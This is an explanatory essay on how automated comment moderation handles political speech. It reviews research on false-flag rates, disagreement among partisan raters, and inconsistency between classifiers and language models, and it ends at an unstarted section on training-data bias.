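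The commenter's earlier comments would help even more, since someone who has spent a month insulting immigrants probably isn't talking about the stadium. But then the site would publish a sentence from one person and block the same sentence from another. That might be right, but it would be very hard to explain to the person who was blocked. An appeal wouldn't help much either, because someone who used a dogwhistle can deny the second meaning and give the same defence as an innocent commenter.

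Human readers often find different implications in the same comment, so asking them doesn't settle the matter. Schouten and colleagues closely examined 47 English comments that all three annotators had agreed contained a toxic implication. In one, written after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, the commenter doubts that God is punishing the country but hopes that Turks will believe it and so resist a religious dictatorship. One annotator thought the main implication concerned harm to Muslim Turks, another thought it concerned President Erdoğan's behaviour, and the third thought it concerned his government's. After discussion, they accepted all three answers as correct. They couldn't reconcile their readings of another comment, which proposed putting Antifa and the Proud Boys, a left-wing and a far-right movement, in one jail cell to fight it out.

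Three annotators answered questions about what each comment implied, such as whom the implication concerns and whether it is about their behaviour or their nature. Depending on the question, all three gave the same answer for between 34 and 82 percent of comments. After they corrected slips and accepted compatible readings, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. This suggests the annotators were careful, but it also means that a tool can name a defensible hidden meaning that the author never thought of. Everyone had also already agreed that these comments implied something, whereas a dogwhistle check runs on every comment, including the great majority with no second meaning.

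### Why most flags can be wrong

In the earlier example, 5 percent of comments broke the rules and about half of the flags were correct. That share falls when violations are rarer. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 comments break a rule, and that the software catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It then makes 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so about 27 percent of its flags are correct.

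Political threads could make this worse, since they contain many of the words and habits that trigger false flags. If the false positive rate doubles to 10 percent, the filter makes 980 false flags and precision falls to 16 percent. But people probably also break the rules more often in political threads, which raises precision. The table shows several combinations of these two rates, with recall held at 90 percent.

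| Comments that break a rule | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 10% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 4% | 10% | 360 | 960 | 27% |
| 3.5% | 5% | 315 | 483 | 39% |
| 6.5% | 5% | 585 | 468 | 56% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |

If both rates double, precision stays the same. Anyone who tracked only precision would conclude that the filter handled politics as well as other topics, even though it was blocking almost twice as many acceptable comments.

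The rows for 3.5 and 6.5 percent use real estimates from Stack Overflow, a programming site. In the site's *the unfriendly robot automatically flagging unwelcoming comments* (2020), the median employee called 6.5 percent of the comments they saw unfriendly. The median was 3.5 percent among moderators, registered users and people who had offered to help make the site more welcoming. With the same filter and the same false positive rate, precision would be 56 percent by the employees' estimate and 39 percent by the other group's, so the filter's apparent quality depends on how strict the people checking it are.

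False flags add up for someone who comments often. If errors were random, a person who posts 20 acceptable comments in a month would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false flag at a 5 percent false positive rate, and an 88 percent chance at a 10 percent rate. But errors cluster around particular words, so a person who writes mostly about Gaza or transgender athletes may lose comments repeatedly while a neighbour who writes about parking never loses any.

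### Checking the flags in an election

The team behind ParityBOT, a Twitter bot, made one of the few measurements of false flags in real political use. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) describes how the bot monitored tweets aimed at women running for office and posted something encouraging when Perspective gave a tweet a high toxicity score. The bot deleted nothing, so a false flag only led to an unnecessary encouraging post.

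During New Zealand's 2020 election, the bot scored 199,578 tweets and flagged the 4,575 (2.3 percent) that scored above 0.9. Three reviewers checked a random sample of 355 flagged tweets and judged 171 of them (48 percent) not toxic. If the sample was typical, about 2,200 of the 4,575 flags were wrong, even though the false positive rate was only about 1 percent.

The three reviewers all read the same 55 tweets, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.22), even though they were all white and of similar class and education. By majority vote, 40 percent of the 55 were false flags. Each of the other 300 tweets had a single reader, and about half of these were judged to be false flags. The low agreement is unsurprising, because the software had already set aside the tweets that were obviously fine. Comer and colleagues had also told the reviewers to call a tweet toxic only if they were quite certain,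 which must have raised the number of false flags.

Most of the published examples are rude. They include "Why are New Zealanders so dumb?", a tweet calling National Party supporters "dumb arses" and another calling some officials idiots for taking months to produce a plan. A newspaper with a rule against insults could reasonably remove all three and would count the flags as correct. Other flags would be harder to defend under any rule, such as the one on a joke asking people to leave a politician's backside alone because he had spent the last lockdown on a horse. The 48 percent therefore measures how often ordinary readers thought the software had overreacted to the way people talk about politics, not how often Perspective flagged polite opinions.

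### What language models change

These failings are often blamed on old software, since a large language model can tell that "Liberals are not stupid" denies an insult and that a report of an air strike isn't a threat. Much of the evidence supports this. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, found that language models clearly outperformed the widely used toxicity classifiers. They also gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the rules of 95 Reddit communities and asked it to moderate each one. Its median precision was 83 percent. Precision would be lower on a site where 2 percent of comments break a rule, because tests like this usually contain a much larger share of violations. Still, if a better model cut the false positive rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the false flags in the 10,000-comment example would drop from 490 to 98.

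Plain instructions also reduce some errors. When Gligorić and colleagues explained in the prompt how mentioning harmful language differs from using it, the models wrongly flagged less counterspeech.

Schouten and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on their Reddit threads with the conversation included. It agreed with the majority of annotators 75 percent of the time on whether an English comment might be toxic. The researchers also looked closely at 47 comments. GPT-4o's account of the implication matched at least one annotator's in 23 cases and differed from all of them in 10. In the other 14, it found no implication. Those misses are some evidence that language models don't find toxic implications everywhere. But the test couldn't show how often the model would find one in an innocent sentence, because people had already found a toxic implication in all 47 comments. The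 researchers expected language models to lean towards calling text toxic, and relied on that tendency when they used GPT-4o to pick out threads worth annotating.

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so its score is a poor guide to how well they would do on the same threads. A site could measure how often its own model flags innocent comments as malicious by running it on a few thousand comments its moderators had approved and counting the flags.

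The benefit also depends on what the site sends the model. Discourse's toxicity detection sends the administrator's instructions and the new post. Unless the forum adds the earlier comments, even the best model would have to classify the reply about the house and the sister without the context that it was part of an argument about refugees at a Pride march.

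## Whether people of different politics agree on what to remove

Even a model that could process the whole thread and recognize every joke would need a standard for which comments to flag. That standard has to come from people, who may not agree on one for political comments.

Whether a comment offends someone, whether it breaks the site's rule and whether the site should remove it are separate questions, so a study of one doesn't answer the others. A voter who likes the senator in the earlier example, "Our senator is a spineless idiot," might take offence and agree that the comment breaks a rule against insults, but still want the site to leave it up because they think people should be free to insult politicians. A voter who dislikes the senator might laugh at the comment but still remove it because they think the rule applies to everyone.

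Strictly speaking, whether a flag is false depends only on whether the comment breaks the rule. But classifiers such as Perspective were trained on ratings that are closer to measuring offence than rule-breaking, and most arguments about political bias are about which comments should be removed.

### What offends each side

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Democrats, Republicans and independents what offended them. They took 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 600 contained "gun", 600 contained "abortion", and the rest could be about anything. Around 20 Americans rated each comment, including at least six from each political group, and each group's verdict was the majority view of its members. The table shows how far the verdicts agreed, measured by kappa.

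| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion comments | Gun comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

The highest agreement score, 0.43, is about the same as that of the two moderators in the earlier example, who each flagged ten comments but had only five in common. On guns, no two groups agreed more than they would have by chance.

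Politics alone doesn't easily explain the gun figures. Independents agreed with neither party, though they should have sided with one or landed in between if the subject only divided the parties. Small panels probably account for some of this, since each group's verdict came from about seven people. Suppose 60 percent of all Republicans would find a comment offensive. A random panel of seven Republicans would vote it offensive 71 percent of the time, so two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 41 percent of the time. The paper gives no kappa for two panels from the same party, so its figures don't show how much of the disagreement is political and how much is this kind of noise. The individual ratings are public, so another team could check.

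The researchers also sought out difficult comments. They ran nine offensive-language classifiers on a much larger collection, and about 10 percent of those comments split the classifiers almost evenly. Such comments made up a third of the general sample that people rated, so people would probably agree more often on an ordinary page of comments.

Some of the disagreement was clearly about opinions. Democrats took offence at a comment that called covid warnings fear-mongering and said "only .006% of people die of covid", and Republicans didn't. The comment contains no insult or swear word, so a site would need a rule about false medical claims to remove it. The two parties were much closer on swearing. Republicans marked 94 percent of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, and Democrats marked 88 percent.

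People also rarely wanted the comments that offended them removed. Democrats and Republicans each thought that 23 percent of the general comments that offended them shouldn't be allowed on social media, compared with 17 percent for independents. For comments about guns, the share was 26 percent for Republicans, 23 percent for Democrats and 14 percent for independents. For comments about abortion, it was 23 percent for Democrats and 21 percent for the other two groups. Democrats and Republicans therefore wanted to remove similar shares of what offended them, though they may have objected to different comments. A site that removed everything that offended either party would remove far more than either party wanted.

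### Guessing what offends the other side

The raters also predicted what would offend the other groups, which the paper calls vicarious offence. Their predictions were poor. On general comments, Democrats' predictions about Republicans matched Republicans' own answers with a kappa of 0.37. Using Democrats' own reactions as the prediction would have given 0.34, so trying to take the other side's view added very little. Republicans predicted Democrats' answers about as well, at 0.38. On abortion, both figures fell to roughly zero.

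In one case, Republicans took offence at a comment saying that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection should be in prison. They expected independents to be offended too, but independents weren't.

Independents and Republicans agreed with each other about which abortion comments would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57, the highest in the comparison, but neither group predicted Democrats' answers better than chance. A moderation team with no Democrats could therefore agree on what offends Democrats and still be wrong. Teams can become lopsided unintentionally. When Weerasooriya and colleagues first recruited raters online without quotas, 66 percent were Democrats and 23 percent were Republicans.

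### Beliefs and personal taste

Party is only a rough guide to the beliefs behind these reactions. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured some of these beliefs directly in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They showed 641 Americans 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that classifiers have often mistaken for abuse. The other five contained swear words but attacked nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

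Conservatives tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but the dialect and the swearing as more offensive. Adding conservatives to a panel of raters could therefore raise the scores of some comments and lower those of others.

More conservative raters tended to take less offence at the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.37, so politics accounted for about 14 percent (the correlation squared) of the variation between raters. A scale of racist beliefs predicted the ratings better, accounting for about 26 percent, though some conservatives would object to the scale because it counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief.

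The researchers used only five posts of each kind, which they chose by hand. In their second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Political lean wasn't a significant predictor for those posts this time, though with so few raters the researchers could have missed a real effect.

Much of the disagreement has nothing to do with groups. For their survey, Kumar and colleagues had five people rate each of 107,620 comments, and raters disagreed in some way on 85 percent of them. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because a single dissenter counts as disagreement. If every rater had a 30 percent chance of going against the usual answer, a panel of five would fail to be unanimous 83 percent of the time. The researchers also deliberately included extra comments from the range where people disagree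 most. An example of such a comment, which Perspective scored at about 0.5, complained that "The Dems are not good because the Repubs are bad" and ended by saying that both parties suck.

The researchers then adjusted the score at which the software would act, first for each demographic group and then for each person. The group adjustment made the software 22 percent more accurate at predicting people's ratings, and the individual adjustment made it 86 percent more accurate. People in the same group evidently differ a great deal, so a panel with the right mix of parties would still include Democrats who disagree with each other.

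### How accurate a classifier looks

Disagreement among raters also changes what it means for a classifier to be accurate. Suppose seven people in ten call a comment toxic, and a classifier does too. The classifier is correct if the test uses the majority's answer, but wrong for three people in ten if the test compares it with each person. No improvement to the classifier could reduce that share.

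*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much disagreement between raters affects a classifier's score. People sometimes give a different answer when they see the same comment again, and this inconsistency should not count against the classifier. The researchers therefore estimated how consistent each rater was, used this to separate stable opinions from slips, and compared the classifier's predictions with the stable opinions. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. On a comment toxicity task, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73.

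The raters in that test weren't sorted by party, so the drop doesn't measure political disagreement. But it shows that a classifier can look nearly perfect while often contradicting the people whose ratings it learned from. Gordon told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that models that must make a single decision will never judge hate speech to everyone's satisfaction. The same applies to language models, however capable, whenever a test compares them with a majority vote.

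### When the question is about a rule

People agree more when they are looking for something they can point to in the text. For *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (2023), Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues gave the same 50 comments to two panels of experienced labellers. The figures below use a scale similar to kappa.

| Question about the comment | Panel with five or more years' experience | Panel with one year's experience |
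|---|---|---|
| Is it profane? | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Is it a threat? | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Is it an insult? | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Is it toxic? | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Would it make you leave the discussion? | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The panels had only six and four members, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, both panels agreed far more about profanity and threats than about toxicity or whether they would leave. The more experienced panel agreed less on toxicity than the other panel did. It agreed nearly as little on insults, which are the problem political comment sections face most often. One comment the researchers discuss tells someone "You're an amusing fellow", which could be an insult or a dry remark.

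A written definition may also bring people of different politics closer together. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) told online workers that they were moderating a website that banned political content. The workers saw tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign, and their choices were compared with those two of the researchers had already made. Without a definition, precision was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.81 for Republicans and 0.63 for everyone else. When workers were shown Twitter's own policy as a definition, all three groups scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

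The study's main claim is that teams with a mix of political affiliations had more than twice the odds of correctly judging whether a tweet was political. The researchers made each team by combining the answers of two or three workers, and counted a tweet as political if any of them said it was.

The tweet-labeling result is weaker support for politically mixed moderation panels than it appears, because the workers judged only whether a tweet was political. People could agree on that and still disagree about whether to remove it. A team that needs only one yes should also find more of the political tweets than a single worker does, but its reported recall was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for a single worker. The participant numbers in the paper don't add up either. The failed predictions on abortion are a better reason to have both parties on a panel, because they show that people can't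 reliably judge on the other side's behalf.

### What people would remove

Democrats and Republicans in the US have similar priorities when asked directly about what to remove. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,357 people in December 2023. Participants imagined running a social media platform and read descriptions of posts about Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people. The descriptions randomly varied the author's party, the author's position in society and the severity of the posts, which ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement. Participants then decided whether to remove the posts and whether to deactivate the account.

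Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to act on a post as its language became more severe, and both gave higher priority to hate speech against Black and Jewish people than to hate speech against white people. Neither group was harsher on authors from the other party. Their priorities clearly differed on only one target, Palestinians. Democrats were more likely to remove posts about Palestinians than posts about white people, while Republicans treated the two alike.

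Democrats wanted to remove more of almost every kind of post than Republicans did, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points. The gap was widest, at 25 points, for dehumanising posts. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to remove even posts attacking white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove those posts, and Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people.

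The paper's subtitle, "Partisans agree on what hate speech to censor", is therefore true of partisans' priorities but not of how much they want removed. A 25-point gap is a serious disagreement for a site that has to decide about each comment. The survey also covered only race and ethnicity, so it doesn't show that people would agree about insults to Trump voters.

Solomon and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier American experiment, which found much less demand for action. In that experiment, fewer than 30 percent of participants wanted to suspend an account that had threatened violence against LGBTQ people, and even fewer did when the target was a Christian, a billionaire or a party supporter. In the 2023 survey, 64 to 85 percent of respondents, depending on their party, would deactivate an account for violent speech against a racial or ethnic group.

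Part of this difference probably comes from the answer options. Participants in the earlier experiment had to choose one of five responses, ranging from doing nothing to suspending the account, so anyone who chose to remove the post didn't count as supporting suspension. About a quarter chose removal, so roughly half wanted either the threat removed or the account suspended. The 2023 survey asked about the posts and the account separately, and it described a series of posts, whereas the earlier experiment showed only one.

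In the earlier experiment, only about one participant in nine chose to remove posts about LGBTQ people that were merely rude or intolerant. That fits the YouTube study, in which people wanted to keep most of what offended them. The experiment also included posts attacking people for being Democrats or Republicans, and participants didn't want much more protection for their own party than for the other. The results suggest that a filter that removes every rude comment would be stricter than most Americans want.

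### Claims that both sides accept are false

People might disagree about removing a false claim only because they disagree about whether it's false. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tried to rule this out. They showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans two headlines each and told them fact-checkers had established that both were false. One headline suited the participant's own party and the other the opposing party.

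Democrats said the platform should remove 69 percent of the headlines, while Republicans said it should remove 34 percent. Among Democrats, 29 percent considered removal censorship, compared with 65 percent of Republicans. The gap in support for removal was about the same among participants who accepted that the headlines were false, so most of it must come from something other than disagreement about whether they were true.

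Favouring one's own party explained little of the disagreement. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove headlines that helped either side. Democrats wanted to remove 75 percent of the headlines that helped Republicans and 64 percent of those that helped Democrats. Among Democrats who agreed that the headlines were false, that difference shrank to 7 points, according to The Conversation.

The remaining difference was in how willing people were in general to have platforms remove things, and it may not be permanent. Appel and colleagues point out that leaders of both parties have championed free speech at different times and on different issues, and that voters may follow their lead. The survey is from 2021 and asked about false headlines, which differ from rude comments. It is most relevant to comments like the one about covid deaths, where a moderator could be sure of the facts and still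 face a political argument about what to do.

### The same order, a different cut-off

Partisans with the same opinions can agree on priorities in one study and hardly agree at all in another. Suppose Democrats and Republicans rank ten comments in the same order, from worst to mildest, but Democrats would remove the worst six and Republicans only the worst four. They make the same decision about eight of the ten, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.62.

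Now suppose a researcher interested in difficult cases keeps only the fourth, fifth, sixth and seventh worst comments. Democrats would remove three of these and Republicans one. They now agree on only half, and kappa falls to 0.20, although nobody has changed their mind.

In a pilot for their survey, Kumar and colleagues found that raters agreed about 90 percent of the time on comments that Perspective scored below 0.1 and 80 percent of the time on those above 0.9, but only 65 percent of the time on those between 0.5 and 0.6. A study that draws heavily on comments with middling scores will therefore find more disagreement than one that includes both incitement and mild criticism.

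Different cut-offs can't fully explain the disagreement, though. If two groups rank comments in the same order and each removes some but not all of them, kappa is above zero, and it is close to zero only if one group removes far more than the other. Kappa between Democrats and Republicans was 0.05 on abortion and slightly negative on guns. Either those figures are mostly noise or the two sides ranked the comments differently.

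Raters of different politics may well have disagreed about the YouTube comments, because they had to judge for themselves how bad each one was. Participants in the 2023 survey were told whether a post dehumanised its target or merely criticised it. In Kubin, von Sikorski and Gray's *Political censorship feels acceptable when ideas seem harmful and false*, people censored material that seemed harmful and false to them, which often came from political opponents. Two people could agree that a site should remove dehumanising comments, and apply that rule regardless of the author's party, but still disagree about whether "Abortion is murder" dehumanises anyone.

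## How often moderation systems disagree with one another

Sites can choose from many moderation programs, and whether a comment stays up can depend on which one they use. Weerasooriya and colleagues, who asked Democrats and Republicans what offended them, also measured how much these programs disagree. They call this disagreement noise, a term from a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Noise is variation between competent judges of the same case, as when two judges would give the same burglar different sentences. It differs from bias, which shifts judgments in a particular direction.

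How often moderation systems disagree doesn't show whether any of them is politically biased. Suppose a site receives 100 acceptable comments from each side of politics. If two filters each wrongly remove ten comments from the left and ten from the right, but not the same ones, they disagree without either favouring a side. If both instead remove the same 18 comments from the right and the same two from the left, they agree perfectly and both are biased against the right.

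### Nine classifiers, three million comments

Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine open-source classifiers on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Eight were copies of the language model BERT, each trained on a different collection of labelled posts, and the ninth was Detoxify. The test only compared the classifiers with each other, so nobody had to decide which comments were really offensive.

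Kappa across all nine classifiers was 0.27 on CNN comments, 0.25 on Fox and 0.22 on MSNBC. No classifier flagged nearly half of the comments. About 17.5 percent were flagged by exactly one, and only 0.03 percent, or about 900 in three million, were flagged by all nine.

For roughly half of the comments, the verdict depended on which classifier a site used. If nine sites each ran a different one, a comment that only one classifier flags would be removed from one site and stay up on the other eight. Someone who posts 20 comments a month would write three or four such comments on average. Appealing to the same software wouldn't help, since it would presumably give the same answer.

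Some of this disagreement comes from differences in strictness. Offensive posts made up 9 percent of one training collection and 83 percent of another, so a classifier trained on the second would tend to flag almost every post. Differences in strictness alone can lower kappa, as with voters who rank comments alike but would remove different numbers of them. If two classifiers rank comments identically, but one flags the worst 5 percent and the other the worst 50 percent, their kappa is only 0.10.

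The classifiers had also learned somewhat different tasks. One training set covered hatred of immigrants and women, another covered toxic remarks on Wikipedia, and the researchers reduced all the labels to "offensive" or "not offensive". A newspaper would probably notice if a filter flagged most of its comments, and adjust it. The audit is good evidence that research classifiers from 2023 were not interchangeable, but it probably overstates how much filters disagree when sites have tuned them for their own use.

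Agreement was also low outside cable news. On nine other collections, kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. It was 0.22 for comments on videos by the conservative Ben Shapiro and 0.26 for those on The Young Turks, a progressive channel.

### Seven systems and "woke people"

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems that a site could rent. Three were Perspective and two moderation endpoints (services that only classify text), from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The other four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

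Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences from a template. Each began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups (17 of them ideological), and made a claim about it, such as "are ruining our country". Most also called for action, ranging from protest to extermination. Only the group changed between versions of a sentence, so any difference in score had to come from the group's name.

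The table gives average scores for hateful sentences about two of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The scores of 0.417 and 0.943 are far apart, but they measure different things. A moderation endpoint's score is its confidence that a text breaks a rule. The language models rated severity from 1 to 10, so GPT-4o's 0.464 is roughly a 5, which the prompt defined as "moderate hate speech". Perspective predicted how raters would react.

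The Mistral endpoint also averaged 0.943 across all 125 groups. It was strict about every group, so its score for "woke people" doesn't show that it singled them out.

The OpenAI endpoint had the lowest score in the table for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians, so overall strictness doesn't explain its scores. The most likely explanation is that it protects a list of groups that includes religions but not political outlooks, like the platform policies described earlier. Such a list should also produce low scores for insults to Trump supporters. A progressive who saw insults to "woke people" stay up while insults to Christians came down might still suspect a political motive.

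Scores varied more for groups defined by education (standard deviation 0.311) and class (0.296) than for ideological groups (0.280). They varied less for groups defined by race (0.231) and sexual orientation (0.194), which most platforms list as protected characteristics.

### From scores to verdicts

What matters to commenters is whether their comment is removed, which depends on the system's threshold as well as the score it assigns. Fasching and Lelkes found that the Mistral endpoint flagged text scoring above 0.629, while OpenAI's flagged text from about 0.40. A comment that scored 0.5 on both would therefore be removed under OpenAI's system but published under Mistral's. Comparing raw scores hides this difference and makes the OpenAI endpoint look more lenient than it was.

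The general language models gave a yes-or-no verdict along with each score, and the researchers estimated the score at which the verdict changed from "no" to "yes". For Mistral Large, this cut-off was about 0.4 for "woke people" and Christians, about 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for some slurs against Black people. Taken literally, these figures mean the model needed a higher score to flag an insult to Asians than one to Christians or "woke people". But Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its figures for those are uncertain. The paper reports these cut-offs but not the share of sentences each system flagged, which a site would need to predict how many comments it would lose.

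Nearly 380,000 of the sentences were friendly or neutral, to test for false flags. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and the Mistral endpoint averaged around 0.1. The Mistral endpoint's averages were above 0.1 for kind remarks about Republicans, blind people and white-collar workers. Those averages are far below its cut-off of 0.629, so they don't show that it would have removed many such remarks.

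The Mistral endpoint gave much higher scores to praise for some groups than for others. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 from Mistral and 0.000 from GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes treat this as disagreement about whether kind words can cancel out a harmful term. It could equally be disagreement about rules, since "All alt-right members are great people" would break a ban on praise for extremist movements but not a ban on insults alone.

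Template sentences don't represent real comments well. One of the milder ones, "All Republicans are ruining our country, and we need to protest against them immediately," resembles something a person might post. But no template quotes an opponent, replies to anyone or makes a joke, which are the things that most often confuse moderation software. The systems might therefore disagree more about real comments, or they might disagree less because real comments are usually milder.

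The prompt didn't define hate speech, so the results also depended on how each language model interpreted the term. When the researchers tried ten different prompts on 1,000 sentences, every model's answers agreed with its own earlier ones at above 0.9 on a scale like kappa, so the differences between models were stable. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the results with human judgements, a comparison that could show which models' answers are closest to readers' own.

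### Commercial services on real comments

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) avoids both the template problem and the problem of scale by comparing the verdicts of five commercial services on 50,000 real comments from Civil Comments, a public collection. Half the comments were hateful, and human annotators had agreed unanimously on every one. The tests date from 2024.

| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
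|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Out of 1,000 acceptable comments, Perspective would have flagged 33 and Google Natural Language 584, though both came from Google. Much of that gap comes from strictness, since Google Natural Language also missed almost no hateful comments. But OpenAI's and Microsoft's services flagged more acceptable comments than Amazon's and also missed more hateful ones. A different threshold alone can't increase both kinds of error, so these services must have ranked some comments differently.

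This is stronger evidence that a site's choice of product matters than either of the larger studies provides, because the verdicts were on comments written by people, and people found those comments easy to judge. It doesn't show how the services would handle the harder comments that divide readers by party, and the companies may have changed the products since.

### The same model, trained twice

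Two systems can disagree even if the same company builds them in the same way. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that were less accurate than a published one and compared the other 35.

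At least one version disagreed with the rest on 34.2 percent of the test posts, and the average pair disagreed on 8.3 percent. For a second classifier, with 16 versions kept from 20 training runs, the figures were 23.9 and 6.9 percent.

On a typical disputed post, about 86 percent of the versions took one view and 14 percent the other, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the uncertainty when they compare the disputed third to court cases in which the judge flips a coin. The disputed share, 34 percent, would also keep rising if the researchers trained more versions, while a real site uses one at a time. The rate of disagreement between pairs of versions is more useful. If a site replaced its classifier with an equally accurate one, about eight verdicts in 100 would change on posts like these.

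The posts were harder to classify than ordinary comments. Several of the test collections were designed to fool classifiers, and the published version got only 58 percent right on one of them. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because the posts were difficult for anyone to judge. But versions also contradicted each other on posts that human annotators had judged unanimously, so noise from training caused some of the disagreement too.

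The noise varied by subject. Versions of the first classifier gave conflicting verdicts on about 35 percent of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30 percent of posts attacking women or men. Someone who argues mostly about gay rights could therefore get less predictable verdicts than someone who argues about other subjects, even if the errors favoured neither side.

A language model can judge the same comment differently without being retrained. To save money, a site may put many comments into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this with batches of 25, then shuffled the same 2,000 items into new batches. In two tasks, judging harm in social media comments and grading pupils' short answers, 11 to 22 percent of the decisions changed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a site that checked only accuracy would miss the inconsistency.

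Those results come from five small models. Four larger ones changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions, and Xie and Alanwar didn't test the biggest commercial models. Rewording the instruction had much less effect than changing the batch. A site could therefore remove a comment about immigration because of the 24 unrelated comments in its batch. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time, and say that a site can avoid most of the extra cost by storing the repeated instructions.

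### Newer models with one written policy

Many of these disagreements arose because the systems had different criteria for what to flag. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 4,000 real posts, many with images, and gave every model the rules of the social network Bluesky. It used AC1 to measure agreement, a statistic that resembles kappa but is less sensitive to how rare a label is. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, scored 0.78. Agreement was higher on the other posts, and adding detailed rules to the policy generally raised it.

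These models agree more than classifiers that each learned a different standard, but the improvement is smaller than it looks for political comments. Only 2.7 percent of a random sample of posts broke a rule. Suppose two models each flag three posts in 100 and have none in common. They agree about the other 94, so the agreement score, AC1, is about 0.94 even though they disagree about every flag. AC1 is more informative on the posts Bluesky had labelled, but six of the nine labels there concerned topics such as nudity, gore and self-harm.

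The models differed in strictness even with identical rules. On the random sample, 55 percent of Gemini 3.5's flags were correct, compared with 31 percent of GPT-5.6's. Based on these figures and how many violations each caught, Gemini flagged about three posts in 100 and GPT-5.6 about five.

One of the models' main disagreements was over whether a post was rude or acceptable. The policy they were given prohibits disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose" but allows harsh ones that contain substantive criticism. Gemma 4 often labeled a post rude, citing the definition, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it acceptable, citing the exceptions. The policy could support either label for "Our senator is a spineless idiot." Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on which model had decided better in only 40 percent of cases.

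Moderation models also disagree about slurs that a group has reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports kappa values from −0.10 to 0.30 between the models' verdicts and human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For one slur, some model families agreed with people more often than chance and others less often. The comparison is imperfect because the people judged whether a use was derogatory, while some of the models checked for hate or harassment.

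Experienced human moderators disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied logs of 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. About one decision in seven was part of a case where moderators took opposite actions. Nearly half of those decisions came from cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the content 95 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when a person acted first.

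The logs end in November 2022, so they provide little evidence of how today's language models would do. They also show a disagreement only if a second moderator reviewed the comment, so one in seven isn't the rate at which two moderators would disagree about a random comment. Some communities may have used bots to hold comments until a person could read them, in which case an approval was routine rather than a correction. But every moderator was human in the other half of the disputed decisions, so bots can't explain those.

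## How training data and prompts give a classifier a political lean

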